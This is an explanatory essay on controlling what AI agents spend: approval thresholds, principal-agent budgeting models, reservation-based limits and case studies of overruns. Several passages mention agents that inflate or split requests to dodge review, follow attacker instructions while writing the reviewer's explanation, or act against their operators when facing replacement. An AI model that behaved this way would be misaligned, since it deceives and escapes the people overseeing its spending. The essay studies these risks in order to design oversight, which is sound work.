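Delay is the most obvious drawback. Supporters reply that much of the dataset agent's five-hour wait comes from filing its claims one at a time. If all thirty items come from the same seller, the agent can list them in a single claim, which cuts the wait to twenty minutes, for two decisions at ten minutes each. But the reviewer then has to read thirty lines and may overlook a duplicate. Filing separate claims at the same time isn't always possible either, because Link warns that an active request may block new ones.

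Supporters also point out that if the principal misses a request, it expires and no money is spent. But the principal may lose the chance to buy. An air fare, for example, may rise or sell out while the request waits, and travel made up more than 40% of spending through Link's agent wallet in one week of November, according to Inc. Russia.

The objection that approvals interrupt the reviewer is harder to answer, especially for compute. If someone took thirty seconds to approve each model call in Microsoft's Deep Research, a median session would take six and a half minutes of their attention, and one of the longest, with 160 calls, would take 80 minutes. The reviewer would also learn little, because a model call has no payee to check and its purpose is often clear only from the calls around it. The usual reply is to require approval only for payments and actions that are hard to undo. That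 is reasonable, but it sets no limit on compute, so the principal still needs a budget for it.

The reviewer also depends on what the agent says. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions can't pay without approval, but it still writes the explanation that the reviewer reads. sysdesign-wiki therefore advises treating the merchant, the web address and the reason in a claim as potentially hostile. An agent with no attacker behind it can also mislead the reviewer by inflating a claim or splitting it into smaller ones.

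Supporters answer that the reviewer can get some of the facts from sources other than the agent. In AP2, the items and the price come from a checkout that the merchant has signed, and the user reads them on a screen that the agent doesn't control. A wallet could also use its own records to show earlier purchases next to each new claim, which would help the reviewer notice six duplicate items.

The reason for the purchase is harder to check this way. The archive can confirm that its licence costs $120, but it doesn't know whether the dataset needs one, and it profits from the sale. A principal who doesn't know the project well enough to judge must rely on the agent's explanation.

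## The case for a budget with review of large requests

In the combined design, the dataset agent files one claim, for the $120 licence, and the principal funds it separately from the account. A reviewer who can't judge 31 explanations may still be able to judge this one, because there is time to read the licence terms and ask someone on the project whether the dataset needs it. Supporters of this design have to explain where the threshold should be and why the licence shouldn't come out of the account.

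### When a review pays for itself

The test for whether a claim is worth reading also determines where the threshold should lie. If a bad request loses the principal its whole amount, *x*, a review that costs *c* pays when

*p* × *d* × *x* > *c*, or *x* > *c* / (*p* × *d*).

This is the test that supporters of itemised approval apply, solved for the size of the request. If a review costs $2, 1% of requests are bad and the reviewer catches all of them, the threshold is $200. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold rises to $400, because each review still costs $2 but prevents half as much loss. The $50 threshold in the dataset example would be right if a review cost $2, 4% of the agent's requests were bad and the reviewer caught all of them.

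The rule leaves out good requests that the reviewer refuses. Suppose a good purchase is worth 20% more to the principal than its price, so that wrongly refusing a $200 request forgoes $40. If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of good requests, the threshold becomes

*x* > *c* / (*p* × *d* − 0.2 × (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If reviewers catch every bad request but also refuse 1% of good ones, the threshold rises from $200 to about $249. If they refuse 5% of good ones, it rises to $20,000, and hardly any purchase is worth reviewing. Refusing a good request does less harm if the agent can explain it and file again, because the principal then loses only time. Waiting time is included in *c*. If each review holds up $3 worth of work, *c* rises from $2 to $5, and the threshold rises from $200 to $500 even if no good requests are refused.

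The rule also treats the price as the loss, but the loss can be much larger, as with the $5 recording that someone had copied without permission. A principal can correct for this by using the possible loss as *x*. A $5 purchase from an unfamiliar site would then go to the reviewer, while a fully refundable $300 purchase might not. In practice, the principal would set different thresholds for different kinds of purchase, including a threshold of zero for sellers the agent has never used.

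Finally, the rule treats *p* and *d* as fixed. Reviewers may catch less as the number of requests grows, and an agent that knows the threshold may change its requests, for example by splitting a purchase to stay under it. Finding the best rule for an agent that adapts requires a model of what the agent wants.

### An account for small projects and an audit for large ones

In *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, Malenko (2018) works out how a company's headquarters should fund a division manager who always wants to spend more. Investment projects arrive at random times, and only the manager sees whether one has arrived and how good it is. Better projects deserve more money, although each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. In the basic version of the model, headquarters never learns what a project turned out to be worth.

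The manager gets a private benefit, such as the prestige of running something larger, from each dollar invested. In Malenko's numerical example this benefit, *γ*, is 0.25 per dollar, so investing $100 is worth $25 to the manager regardless of what it earns for the company. Without checks, she would report every project as excellent and make up projects when she had none.

Headquarters can keep the manager honest by auditing a project before funding it, which has a fixed cost and reveals the project's quality with certainty, or by letting her spend now and giving her less to spend later. Malenko proves that the best combination is an account plus a threshold. The manager spends freely from the account, which headquarters replenishes over time. If a project deserves more than the threshold amount, she passes it to headquarters for an audit. Headquarters then pays for the whole project without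 touching her account if she told the truth, but empties the account and funds nothing more if she exaggerated.

The account follows from the projects that headquarters doesn't audit. If one unaudited report left the manager better off than another, she would always send that one, so all of them have to be worth the same to her. Investing *k* dollars gives her *γk* today, and must therefore cost her *γk* in the future:

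Δ*W* = −*γk*,

where *W* is the value to her of everything she can still expect. An account has exactly this effect, because each dollar she draws is a dollar she can't invest later. She is then indifferent between spending it now and spending it later, and has no reason to depart from the timing that headquarters prefers. Indifference is a weak form of loyalty, though. A manager with even a slight preference for one kind of project would no longer divide the money as headquarters wants.

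The audit already prevents the agent from lying, so approved requests can be funded separately from its account. Charging the account as well would not make the agent more honest and would leave less money for good projects later. If the dataset agent had to pay for the approved licence from its account, it could no longer afford all the recordings.

The threshold exists because an audit costs the same for any project, while the potential harm from skipping one grows with the project's size. The dataset agent's account has $30 to spare, so an unreviewed purchase of $20 leaves enough for every recording. A $50 purchase would leave it four recordings short, and a $120 purchase eighteen short. At some size, the damage to the rest of the work exceeds the price of a review. Malenko therefore finds that headquarters should audit a large enough project even when the account could easily cover it.

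The threshold depends mainly on the cost of an audit. When audits cost more, headquarters audits only larger projects and replenishes the account faster, since the manager has to fund more projects from it. Malenko found this pattern in every numerical case he tried but didn't prove it. The threshold also varies with the account's balance, so a constant $50 is a simplification.

The account grows in proportion to what is left in it, up to a limit, so money spent today also reduces later top-ups. If it instead returned to $180 on the first of every month, waste in one month would not reduce what the agent could spend in the next.

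### The assumptions behind the result

Full separate funding depends on a perfect audit. Malenko also considers a cheap audit that sometimes reveals nothing, alongside a more expensive one that always works. Headquarters then sets two thresholds, using no audit for small projects, the cheap audit for medium ones and the expensive audit for large ones. If the cheap audit reveals nothing, headquarters still pays in full for the smaller medium projects but makes the manager contribute to the larger ones from her account. For agents, an automated check could handle medium requests and a person could handle large ones. A reviewer who couldn't tell whether the dataset needed the licence could approve the purchase on condition that the agent paid $30 of the price from its own account.

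Another assumption is that every dollar invested gives the manager the same private benefit, whatever the project. An agent that gained more from one kind of purchase would favour it, and a falling balance would no longer offset that gain exactly. The manager must also care about future budgets. Otherwise, a low or empty account would not deter her.

Headquarters must also keep auditing even though the audits never catch anyone. In Malenko's solution, the manager always tells the truth about large projects because she knows headquarters will check. A principal who looked only at the results would see no bad requests, set *p* to zero in the simple rule and stop reviewing, and the exaggeration would return. The simple rule therefore suits errors and instructions planted by attackers, which occur whether or not anyone reviews, while Malenko's threshold is for an agent that behaves because it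 expects a review.

If headquarters can see some results later, it can use the account to reward good judgement. Malenko shows that, when audits are too costly to use, headquarters should add money after a verified success and take some away after an investment that doesn't produce one. For example, the dataset agent could receive a top-up for its next dataset if the current one passes a test for unique entries.

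Large companies already use something like this design. In a 2017 survey of 115 firms by Hoang and colleagues, which Malenko cites, 97% required central approval for investments above a formal threshold. The firms made an estimated 40% of their capital spending without central approval. This is evidence that companies can run such a system, though it doesn't show that the system reduces waste.

### How much unspent money should carry over

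A spending account like Malenko's never expires, but many real budgets do, and public bodies often rush to spend what is left before the year ends. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, keeps the annual budget and asks what share of the unspent money should carry over and which spending the principal should audit.

The model covers two years with the same budget in each. Each year the agent privately learns how much spending the work needs. A dollar spent on those needs is worth a dollar to both the agent and the principal, who bears the cost of the funds. A dollar spent beyond them is worth nothing to the principal but is worth *α* to the agent, where *α* is between zero and one dollar. The agent therefore meets the needs first and, if there are no audits or carry-over, wastes the rest of the budget.

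If a share *R* of unspent money carries over, the agent saves until

*α* = *R* × (the chance that next year's needs exceed next year's budget).

The left side is what the agent gets from wasting one more dollar, and the right side is what it gets from saving one. Suppose the budget is $100 a year, needs are equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200, and *α* is 0.2. Siemroth's formula then gives these amounts for a first year with no needs and no audit.

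| Share carried over | Saved in year 1 | Wasted in year 1 | Budget in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 50% | $40 | $60 | $120 |
| 80% | $62.50 | $37.50 | $150 |
| 100% | $60 | $40 | $160 |

The agent saves slightly more when 80% carries over than when everything does, because it has to put more aside to be equally safe next year. Siemroth compares this to people who save more for retirement when returns fall. The drawback for the principal is that the agent starts the second year with $10 less for real needs. The best share in this example is therefore above 80%, and it is below 100% if the principal's cost of funds is high enough. If the agent values waste at more than half a dollar per dollar, full carry-over is best. Most of the gain comes from allowing carry-over at all. Moving from no carry-over to full carry-over cuts waste by $60 in this example, and lowering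 the share to 80% cuts it by another $2.50.

Siemroth's audits differ from Malenko's in that the principal looks at the total for the year, after the agent has spent the money. An audit can't stop a bad purchase, so it works only by deterrence. If carry-over doesn't lead the agent to save, the principal should audit only totals above a threshold. For the second year, and with a budget large enough for every possible need, the best threshold is

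audit cost / cost of funds.

If an audit costs $2 and the cost of funds is five cents per dollar, the threshold is $40. Raising it by a dollar lets an agent with low needs waste one more dollar, but saves the principal from auditing an agent whose needs are just above the old threshold. The extra waste becomes more likely as the threshold rises, and at $40 it balances the saving on audits. Like *c* / (*p* × *d*), the formula divides the cost of a check by a loss per dollar. If the budget may fall short of the needs, many honest agents will spend all of it, and the principal may do better with no audits than by auditing every agent that does so.

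The first year is an exception if carry-over does lead the agent to save. With full carry-over in the example above, an agent with few needs spends $40 and keeps $60. A total close to $100 then indicates real needs, because an agent with money to waste would have saved some of it. The principal can skip the largest totals and audit a range in the middle. To reduce the low-need agent's spending from $40 to $30, for instance, the principal would audit totals between $30 and $50. The range has to extend above $40, or the agent could avoid the audit by spending slightly more.

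All of this assumes a punishment worse than anything the agent could gain by wasting both years' budgets. Siemroth leaves open which audits are best if the punishment is weak.

### Whether AI agents behave like managers

That open case may be the usual one for AI agents. Ye and Tan point out that operators typically discard agents built on language models after one task, so sanctions on the agent have no purpose. They instead attribute an overrun to how the parent agent divided the budget. Their shared pool for unspent money is efficient for the principal but doesn't benefit the agent that saved it. By contrast, a manager in Malenko's model saves because she will still be there to spend the money later.

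Within a single task, a limited budget can still restrain an agent, but only while it has things left to buy. Once the dataset agent has bought its thirtieth recording, it has little reason to save the remaining money, like a department at the end of the financial year. A principal should expect the budget to restrain it least at that point.

An agent that lasts longer might have more reason to save. Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that how much weight an agent gives to future rewards depends on its lasting identity and memory, and treats a replaced agent as giving them none. Some personal assistants, such as OpenClaw, already keep their memory between tasks, but according to Su, these products don't adjust an agent's resources based on its past performance.

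Su also tested the effect of describing incentives in an agent's instructions without changing its resources. In 240 runs with two models and sixty tasks, the added wording had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources agents received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Promising an agent a larger account next month may therefore achieve little. However, the experiment measured success rather than thrift, and the extra resources may have helped just by allowing more computation. Su's evidence on long-lasting incentives comes from a simulation whose agents were designed to respond to incentives.

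Rauba and colleagues defend such models by arguing that training can produce conflicting goals without any human motive behind them. They cite simulated tests in which AI models that faced replacement acted against the people they worked for. Economic behaviour can also emerge from simple trial and error. Sreenivas and Larson used basic learning algorithms to simulate a principal and an agent, in which the agent chose which model to use and how many tokens to spend on a task. Both sides moved towards the strategies the theory predicts, although these algorithms are far simpler than a language model.

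Given these findings, AI agents seem more likely to share the manager's bias than her thrift. If a developer rewards an agent only for finishing tasks and doesn't penalise it for using compute, training may well teach it to ask for more. The agent would have no chance to learn the value of an unspent balance. The developer could teach it this by training it on series of tasks that share one account and rewarding the combined result. The trained model might then save for later tasks even if each copy of it worked on only one. Without such training, an agent could overspend as Malenko describes but not respond to the remedy.

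Parts of the combined design work regardless of what the agent values. Software at the card or wallet can send every payment above $50 to a reviewer, whereas headquarters has to rely on the manager to submit her large projects. The simple threshold rule needs only estimates of *p* and *d*, which a principal can get by checking a sample of past requests and planting a few bad ones. A principal who doubts that the agent values savings can also put $150 in the account instead of $180 and release the other $30 only on request. The agent would then have no money left after buying the last recording.

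## Whether spending limits hold

A $180 account or a $300 budget protects the principal only if software refuses the request that would exceed it. This is difficult because nobody knows the exact price of a model call until the model finishes replying. Some programs therefore add up the cost after each call and stop the agent once the total reaches the limit. Such a program will start another call with only one cent left, whatever that call costs, which is how Anthropic's 50-cent session could end at 53 cents.

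Spending goes only slightly over the limit when calls are cheap and run one after another. If no call costs more than 50 cents, a $300 budget ends below $300.50. But if a hundred sub-agents are each running a call when the total reaches $300, the bill can come close to $350. A principal can overspend by at most the largest cost of one call multiplied by the number of calls running when the total reaches the limit.

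### Reserving the cost before the call

To prevent any overshoot, the software has to set money aside before the call runs, much as a hotel blocks an amount on a guest's card at check-in. This takes four steps:

1. Estimate the most that the next call could cost.
2. Add this to what the agent has already spent and what other running calls have reserved. If the sum exceeds the budget, refuse the call.
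3. Otherwise, reserve the estimated amount and run the call.
4. When the call finishes, record its true cost and release the rest of the reservation.

The software can make the estimate because it has the text the model will read, and because providers let the caller set a maximum length for the reply. Suppose the text has 68,000 tokens, the reply may have up to 8,000, and the provider charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The call can cost at most 20.4 cents for reading and 12 cents for writing, so the software reserves 32.4 cents. If the reply has only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 21.9 cents and the software returns the other 10.5 cents to the budget. A fixed-price purchase is simpler because the software can just reserve the price.

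If *S* is the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved by running calls, *m* the most the next call could cost and *B* the budget, the call may run only if

*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*.

A call can start only if the amount already spent (*S*), the amount reserved for unfinished calls (*R*) and the call's estimated maximum cost (*m*) total no more than the budget (*B*). Starting the call adds *m* to *R*, so *S* + *R* is still no more than *B*. When the call finishes, its actual cost replaces *m* in the total. That cost is no more than *m*, so the total can't rise. Spending therefore never exceeds the budget, provided that the estimate really is a maximum, every call goes through the check and the agent can't alter the limit.

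### Three sub-agents with one balance

Checking the balance before each call doesn't keep an agent within its budget unless the cost of the call is also reserved. Suppose an agent has spent $6 of a $10 budget and starts three sub-agents at the same time, each of which has to make a $3 call. If all three check the balance before any call is charged, each finds $4 left and goes ahead. Together they spend $9, which brings the total to $15, or $5 over budget.

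Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a design for software that runs agents, separates these two kinds of check. A preflight check rejects a call that can't fit in the budget but holds nothing for a call that can. A reservation holds the amount until the call is over. With reservations, only one of the three calls runs:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the calls | $6 | $0 | $4 |
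| Sub-agent A requests $3 and gets it | $6 | $3 | $1 |
| Sub-agents B and C request $3 each and are refused | $6 | $3 | $1 |
| A's call finishes and costs $3 | $9 | $0 | $1 |

If A's call had cost only $1, the balance would have returned to $3, and B could have made its call by retrying. The software that refuses a call should therefore tell the sub-agent whether to retry later or give up, since the only obstacle may be another agent's open reservation.

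The software also has to check the balance and make the reservation as one indivisible step. Otherwise, B could check the balance between A's check and A's reservation, and both would go ahead. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which makes each sub-agent wait until the one before it has finished both operations.

Another solution is to divide the balance beforehand. If three sub-agents each get a third of the remaining $4, none of them can spend the others' share, and they don't have to coordinate. But none of them can make a $3 call with $1.33, even though the undivided balance would cover one. A shared balance with reservations therefore makes better use of a small budget, though separate shares are easier to implement correctly.

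### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source projects, dating from 2023 to 2026, in which agents overran their users' budgets. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also uses it to present and test his own budgeting library.

Khan started with popular agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and users report faults. A project qualified if it offered a budget or token limit, or if the title of one of its fault reports mentioned overspending. He searched the reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" and found 167 candidates. He kept the 110 that gave a loss or a multiplied token count, described how the failure happened, or included an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. These consist of the 63 confirmed cases, 28 in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget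 feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature and five borderline cases.

Khan grouped all 110 reports by cause. The counts below therefore include reports in which nobody lost money.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Text that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that kept growing | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 |
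| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Limits failed in some of these projects. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a token limiter didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop, so the text could grow between checks. Other limits stopped work too early. A published example for Pydantic AI, another framework, couldn't finish because it hit its own default token limit.

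Most of the losses Khan describes are modest. The largest, about $2,150 reported by one user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got stuck in a loop while condensing its own text. Projects often fixed faults within a day or two of the report.

Khan also found no case in which a limit stopped an overrun before somebody had paid for it. Users report unexpected bills but seldom report limits that worked, so the catalogue would look the same even if limits had stopped thousands of other overruns.

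The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose many of the projects for their overruns and nobody knows how many agent runs had none. Sixty-three overruns would be one in ten if there were 630 runs, and one in a million if there were 63 million. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agents and projects also grew, so Khan doesn't treat the rise as evidence that overruns are becoming more common.

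Khan tested whether his search terms had created the pattern by looking at 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems. He found relevant reports in 12 of them, which makes it less likely that the problem is confined to a few badly built projects. But this is a share of projects, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs across runs. Khan also coded these reports by himself, most of them from only the title and the first comment.

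A second person coded the reports in the main catalogue without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed 89% of the time on whether a report described a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. Their agreement score was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the eight causes it was only 0.44, so the table's counts are only a rough guide to what goes wrong. The headline figure of 63 also has a weakness, because it comes from a separate grouping that Khan made himself, and the labels the two coders compared don't reproduce it.

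### How limits performed in tests

Khan then built a small version of the parallel case. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each had one call to make to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. Each call cost 23 units, so all three cost 69. In the careless version, each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. It went over budget in all 30 runs.

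Khan compared it with three disciplined designs. Two used a shared balance with a lock and a reservation, one written in Python and the other in Rust. The third, also in Rust, divided the budget among the sub-agents beforehand, and Khan tested it with two budgets. None of the three designs exceeded its budget.

| Design | Budget | Calls that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock or reservation | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
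| Shared balance with lock and reservation, Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with lock and reservation, Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The Rust version with a shared balance spent only one unit because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt, so its spending isn't comparable with the other versions'. Its reservation was the same size as theirs.

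A limit can hold by preventing useful work. Each call had to reserve 31 units, so a budget of 60 couldn't cover two reservations, even though two calls would have used only 46. When the budget was split into separate shares, each of the three sub-agents had 20 units, too few to reserve a call, so no calls ran. Raising the budget to 100 gave each sub-agent 33 units, and all three calls went through.

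Khan's experiment demonstrates how careless code can overspend, and he presents it that way. The score of 30 out of 30 doesn't mean that such code always overspends. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer each time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated 30 times. He also chose a budget that three calls were bound to exceed. The same code stayed within budgets of 69 or more.

Better evidence that reservation works comes from 160 runs in which Khan varied the randomness of two models' output. No run went over budget, and the software never refused a call it should have allowed. Zero failures in 160 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

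For an agent that makes one call at a time, Khan's library did no better than a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates. Both stayed within budget in all 30 runs. When there are several sub-agents, the library also protects against programmers' mistakes. In Rust, a program can hand over a value so that the original owner can no longer use it. Khan's budgets work this way, so a program that lets two sub-agents use the same budget won't compile. However, none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so their developers would have to rely on a lock or on a limit outside the program.

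Common tools did worse than the four-line counter. Khan gave an agent a task that set off a retry loop, with a budget of two cents, and ran it on five existing setups. All five went over budget in every run. Three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns, which does not reliably limit cost because one step can be far more expensive than another. In another comparison, with a budget of about half a cent, spending under this kind of limit reached as much as 1,395% of the budget. The other two setups, one of which was LiteLLM's gateway, tracked spending, but only after each call.

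These results make checking after the call look worse than it usually is, because one extra call uses a large share of a two-cent budget but a negligible share of a $300 one. Limits on steps are a more serious problem, because a step count is no better a guide to cost when the budget is larger. Khan's software also passed one test at the half-cent budget simply by refusing to start.

Software that can reserve money may still allow overspending if developers don't use the reservation feature for every call. Agent Contracts let a research agent exceed its token allowance in Ye and Tan's own experiment, but stayed within budget in Khan's tests when every call went through its advance check.

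### When the estimate is too high

A safe estimate is usually far too high. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations pulled up the average. He calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500.

How much this matters depends on how the company pays. If the provider bills monthly, a reservation is only an entry in the company's own records, and the excess disappears once the call finishes. If the company has to deposit money first, the reservation ties up working capital.

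Over-reservation also leaves part of the budget unused. In a trial with Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of five cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the software blocked the other 18. At the average cost of about 0.18 cents per task, the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more. But the software reserved 5.64 times the true cost, or about 1.04 cents per task, which was more than the budget had left.

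The unused amount is never more than about one reservation. With a $300 budget and the same tasks, it would still be about a cent. Reserving too much has a larger effect on parallel work. If $4 is left and each call costs 50 cents, eight calls could run at once. If the software reserves 6.2 times that amount for each call, or $3.10, only one can run.

Making the estimate more accurate adds either risk or delay. One of Khan's alternatives adjusts its estimates as it observes real costs, and reserves a median of 2.11 times the true cost with no delay. Another gets an exact token count before each call, which lowers reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the true cost but takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. In a session of 160 calls, that adds between two and a half and nearly five minutes, which hardly matters for an agent working overnight.

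### When the estimate is too low

A spending limit does not hold if the software underestimates how many tokens a call will use. When Khan simulated his method in Python with a cruder token estimate, spending on Anthropic's models reached 168% of the budget, even though the software reserved money before every call. Much of the underestimate came from descriptions of complicated tools, for which a simple estimate based on text length gave little more than half the tokens that Anthropic charged for. Khan's library therefore doubles its estimate for Anthropic's models, which leaves only a small margin in the worst case he observed.

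The largest gap concerns reasoning models, which produce a lot of intermediate text before they answer. Providers charge for this text even when they don't show it to the customer. According to Khan, the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover it; his examples are OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1. In the earlier example, the software reserved 12 cents for a reply of up to 8,000 tokens. If the model first produced 30,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, that would cost another 45 cents, and the reservation would cover barely half of the call.

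Khan reports that first estimates of the amount of hidden reasoning have been wrong by a factor of ten. For models with hidden reasoning, he recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit and reservation as a backup. This considerably narrows where his results apply, since agents often run on models that reason before acting. Before relying on a reservation, a principal should make a few test calls and check the bill to see whether the chosen model's reply limit includes reasoning.

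The final step, recording the true cost, can also go wrong. The software normally calculates the cost from the provider's token count, which may be missing if the program cancels a reply partway through. If the software treats a missing count as zero, it releases the reservation even though the agent has spent the money. A price rise during a long session also makes the recorded cost too low, because the software keeps using the old price.

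Khan considers a limit on the provider's servers the better choice when the agent uses only one provider, because no mistake in the customer's own program can get around it. But such a limit can't cap total spending across several providers, so the customer's own software has to track that total.

### Crashes and software bugs

A long-running agent also has to keep accurate spending records after a crash. Suppose the software has reserved $3 for a call and the computer fails before the reply arrives. If the software loses the reservation when it restarts, it may spend the same $3 again. If it never releases open reservations, a few crashes can use up the budget without buying anything.

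Zhang's Agent libOS writes the reservation for a call to permanent storage before sending the call. After a restart, the software releases the reserved money only if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have started and there is no better measurement of its cost, the software charges the full reservation. It doesn't repeat the call automatically, because the provider may already have carried it out. This protects the budget, but a call that cost $1 may be recorded as $3 if that was the amount reserved, and a person may have to find out what happened before the agent can continue.

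In Zhang's design, each charge counts against the sub-agent that made the call, the agent that started it and every agent further up, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the budget. Docker's program works the same way in this respect. Starting a second agent from a saved state doesn't increase the budget either, because its allowance has to be reserved from the current parent's budget.

Agent libOS limits calls, tokens, bytes and processing time, but it doesn't count money. It can record several attempts after a connection failure as one model call, and Zhang warns that the counters don't match what the provider charges. A principal who wants to spend no more than $300 still needs a dollar limit at the provider or the gateway.

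Even simple budget arithmetic can contain serious errors. Sikaroudi reports two in Concordat, the library whose approval gate stopped agents from changing airline bookings without a "yes". Concordat also gives each agent a budget, and an agent that hands work to another agent transfers part of its budget with it. One error was that version 0.0.3 accepted negative transfers, so a parent agent with $10 that transferred minus $5 would have ended up with $15.

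The same version tracked spending against a dollar budget but didn't stop the agent when the budget ran out. A principal who had set a budget would have believed it was a hard limit. Version 0.0.4 fixed both bugs. Dollar limits in Concordat still depend on the developer, because the library has no model prices and the application has to report each charge.

Neither bug would have shown up as long as agents transferred positive amounts and stayed within their budgets. A principal can look for such faults by giving an agent a budget of a few cents and a task that costs more, then comparing the provider's bill with the limit. The test should include several sub-agents running at once and a crash during a call, because a limit that works for one agent can fail in both situations.

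### Two cases of overspending

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes a company's accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. The agent made more than 15,000 calls to outside services in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted the company's business transactions, though no attacker was involved.

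The average call cost about $3.30, so a $50 review threshold would have let every call through. A spending alert would have helped only slightly more, because the agent spent at least $14 a second. If a person had taken ten minutes to respond, the agent would already have spent more than $8,000.

A hard limit of $300 would have stopped the agent after about 22 seconds, and checking the total after each call would have been enough to enforce it. The agent made more than four calls a second, so some may well have overlapped, but even twenty running at once would have exceeded the limit by only about $67. For a runaway loop like this one, checking after each call instead of reserving money beforehand might cost tens of dollars, compared with the tens of thousands that having no hard limit can cost. A spending limit would not have undone the damage to the company's transactions, but it would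 have left the loop much less time to cause it.

In the other case, Jenkins's $1,000 weekend of coding, no software failed. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Jenkins paid for tokens from a prepaid balance. Such a balance is normally a hard limit, since an empty account can't pay for another call, but he had set his to refill automatically. The limit then determined only how often his card was charged. He could have kept automatic refills but capped their number, for example at one a month, so that the second would have needed his approval.

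The cost built up while Jenkins was giving the agent instructions from his phone. He blames part of it on the agent's mistakes and part on conversations that drifted towards things he didn't want. Each call may have looked reasonable at the time. He told Lichtenberg that he had no way to get a refund or dispute the charge. He has since moved simpler tasks to cheaper models, which reduces the cost of each call but doesn't cap the total.

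## Whether agents can forecast and pace their spending

A hard limit stops an agent at the amount the principal chose, even if that amount was wrong. The principal can look up sellers' prices for the dataset's purchases, but nobody publishes the compute cost of assembling a dataset, so the $5 limit at the gateway was a guess. If the work costs $8, the agent stops with the dataset unfinished, and if it costs $2, a loop can waste another $3 before the limit stops it.

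Itemised approval needs a forecast too. When an agent requests $5 for compute, it is estimating the cost of work it hasn't done yet. If the estimate is too low, the agent has to file a second request partway through, and the principal must either pay more or lose the work the first $5 paid for.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Bai and colleagues asked the eight models in their study of software repairs to forecast how many tokens each repair would take. The models could look through the code and run commands first, but had to submit an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which explains about 15% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it when forecasting how much text it would write. Most models were worse at forecasting how much text they would read, which accounts for most of the cost.

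All eight models' estimates tended to be too low. The models had nothing to gain from a high estimate, so the test measured honest error rather than the deliberately inflated requests that theories of budgeting predict.

Forecasting also costs money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the forecast as on the repair, and GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the repair, and their forecasts were no better.

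Even a good forecaster would often be wrong, because the same task can cost different amounts each time. When the same model tried the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Human judgement of difficulty is also only a rough guide to cost. Of the repairs that experts expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the token cost of a new coding task, so the principal may not have to rely on the agent's own forecast.

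### Forecasts during the work

An agent halfway through a task has more information about the task's cost than one that hasn't started. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in four environments whether models use that information.

| Environment | Work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushing two boxes to their targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answering questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens |
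| SWE-bench | Repairing real software faults | 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Running a firm's stock, credit and production for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space |

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each model first did the tasks while the researchers recorded every step. They then replayed each recording to the same model, paused it after every turn except the last, and asked how much more the task would take. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare that it could no longer finish within the limit. It could see what it had used so far, but nothing that came later. Because the researchers asked during a replay, forecasting did not add to the usage recorded for the task.

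Lin and colleagues scored three abilities. One was judging at each turn whether the task was still feasible. Another was recognising runs that would fail, with penalties for both missed failures and false alarms. The third was giving a useful range on runs that succeeded. If the true remaining cost is *R* and the model's bounds are *l* and *h*, the range scores

1 − (*h* − *l*)/*R* if *R* lies between *l* and *h*, and 0 otherwise.

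The score can't fall below zero. If a task needs another $10, a forecast of $8 to $12 scores 0.6. A forecast of $5 to $15 includes $10 but scores zero because it is too wide to be useful, and a forecast of $6 to $9 scores zero because it doesn't include $10.

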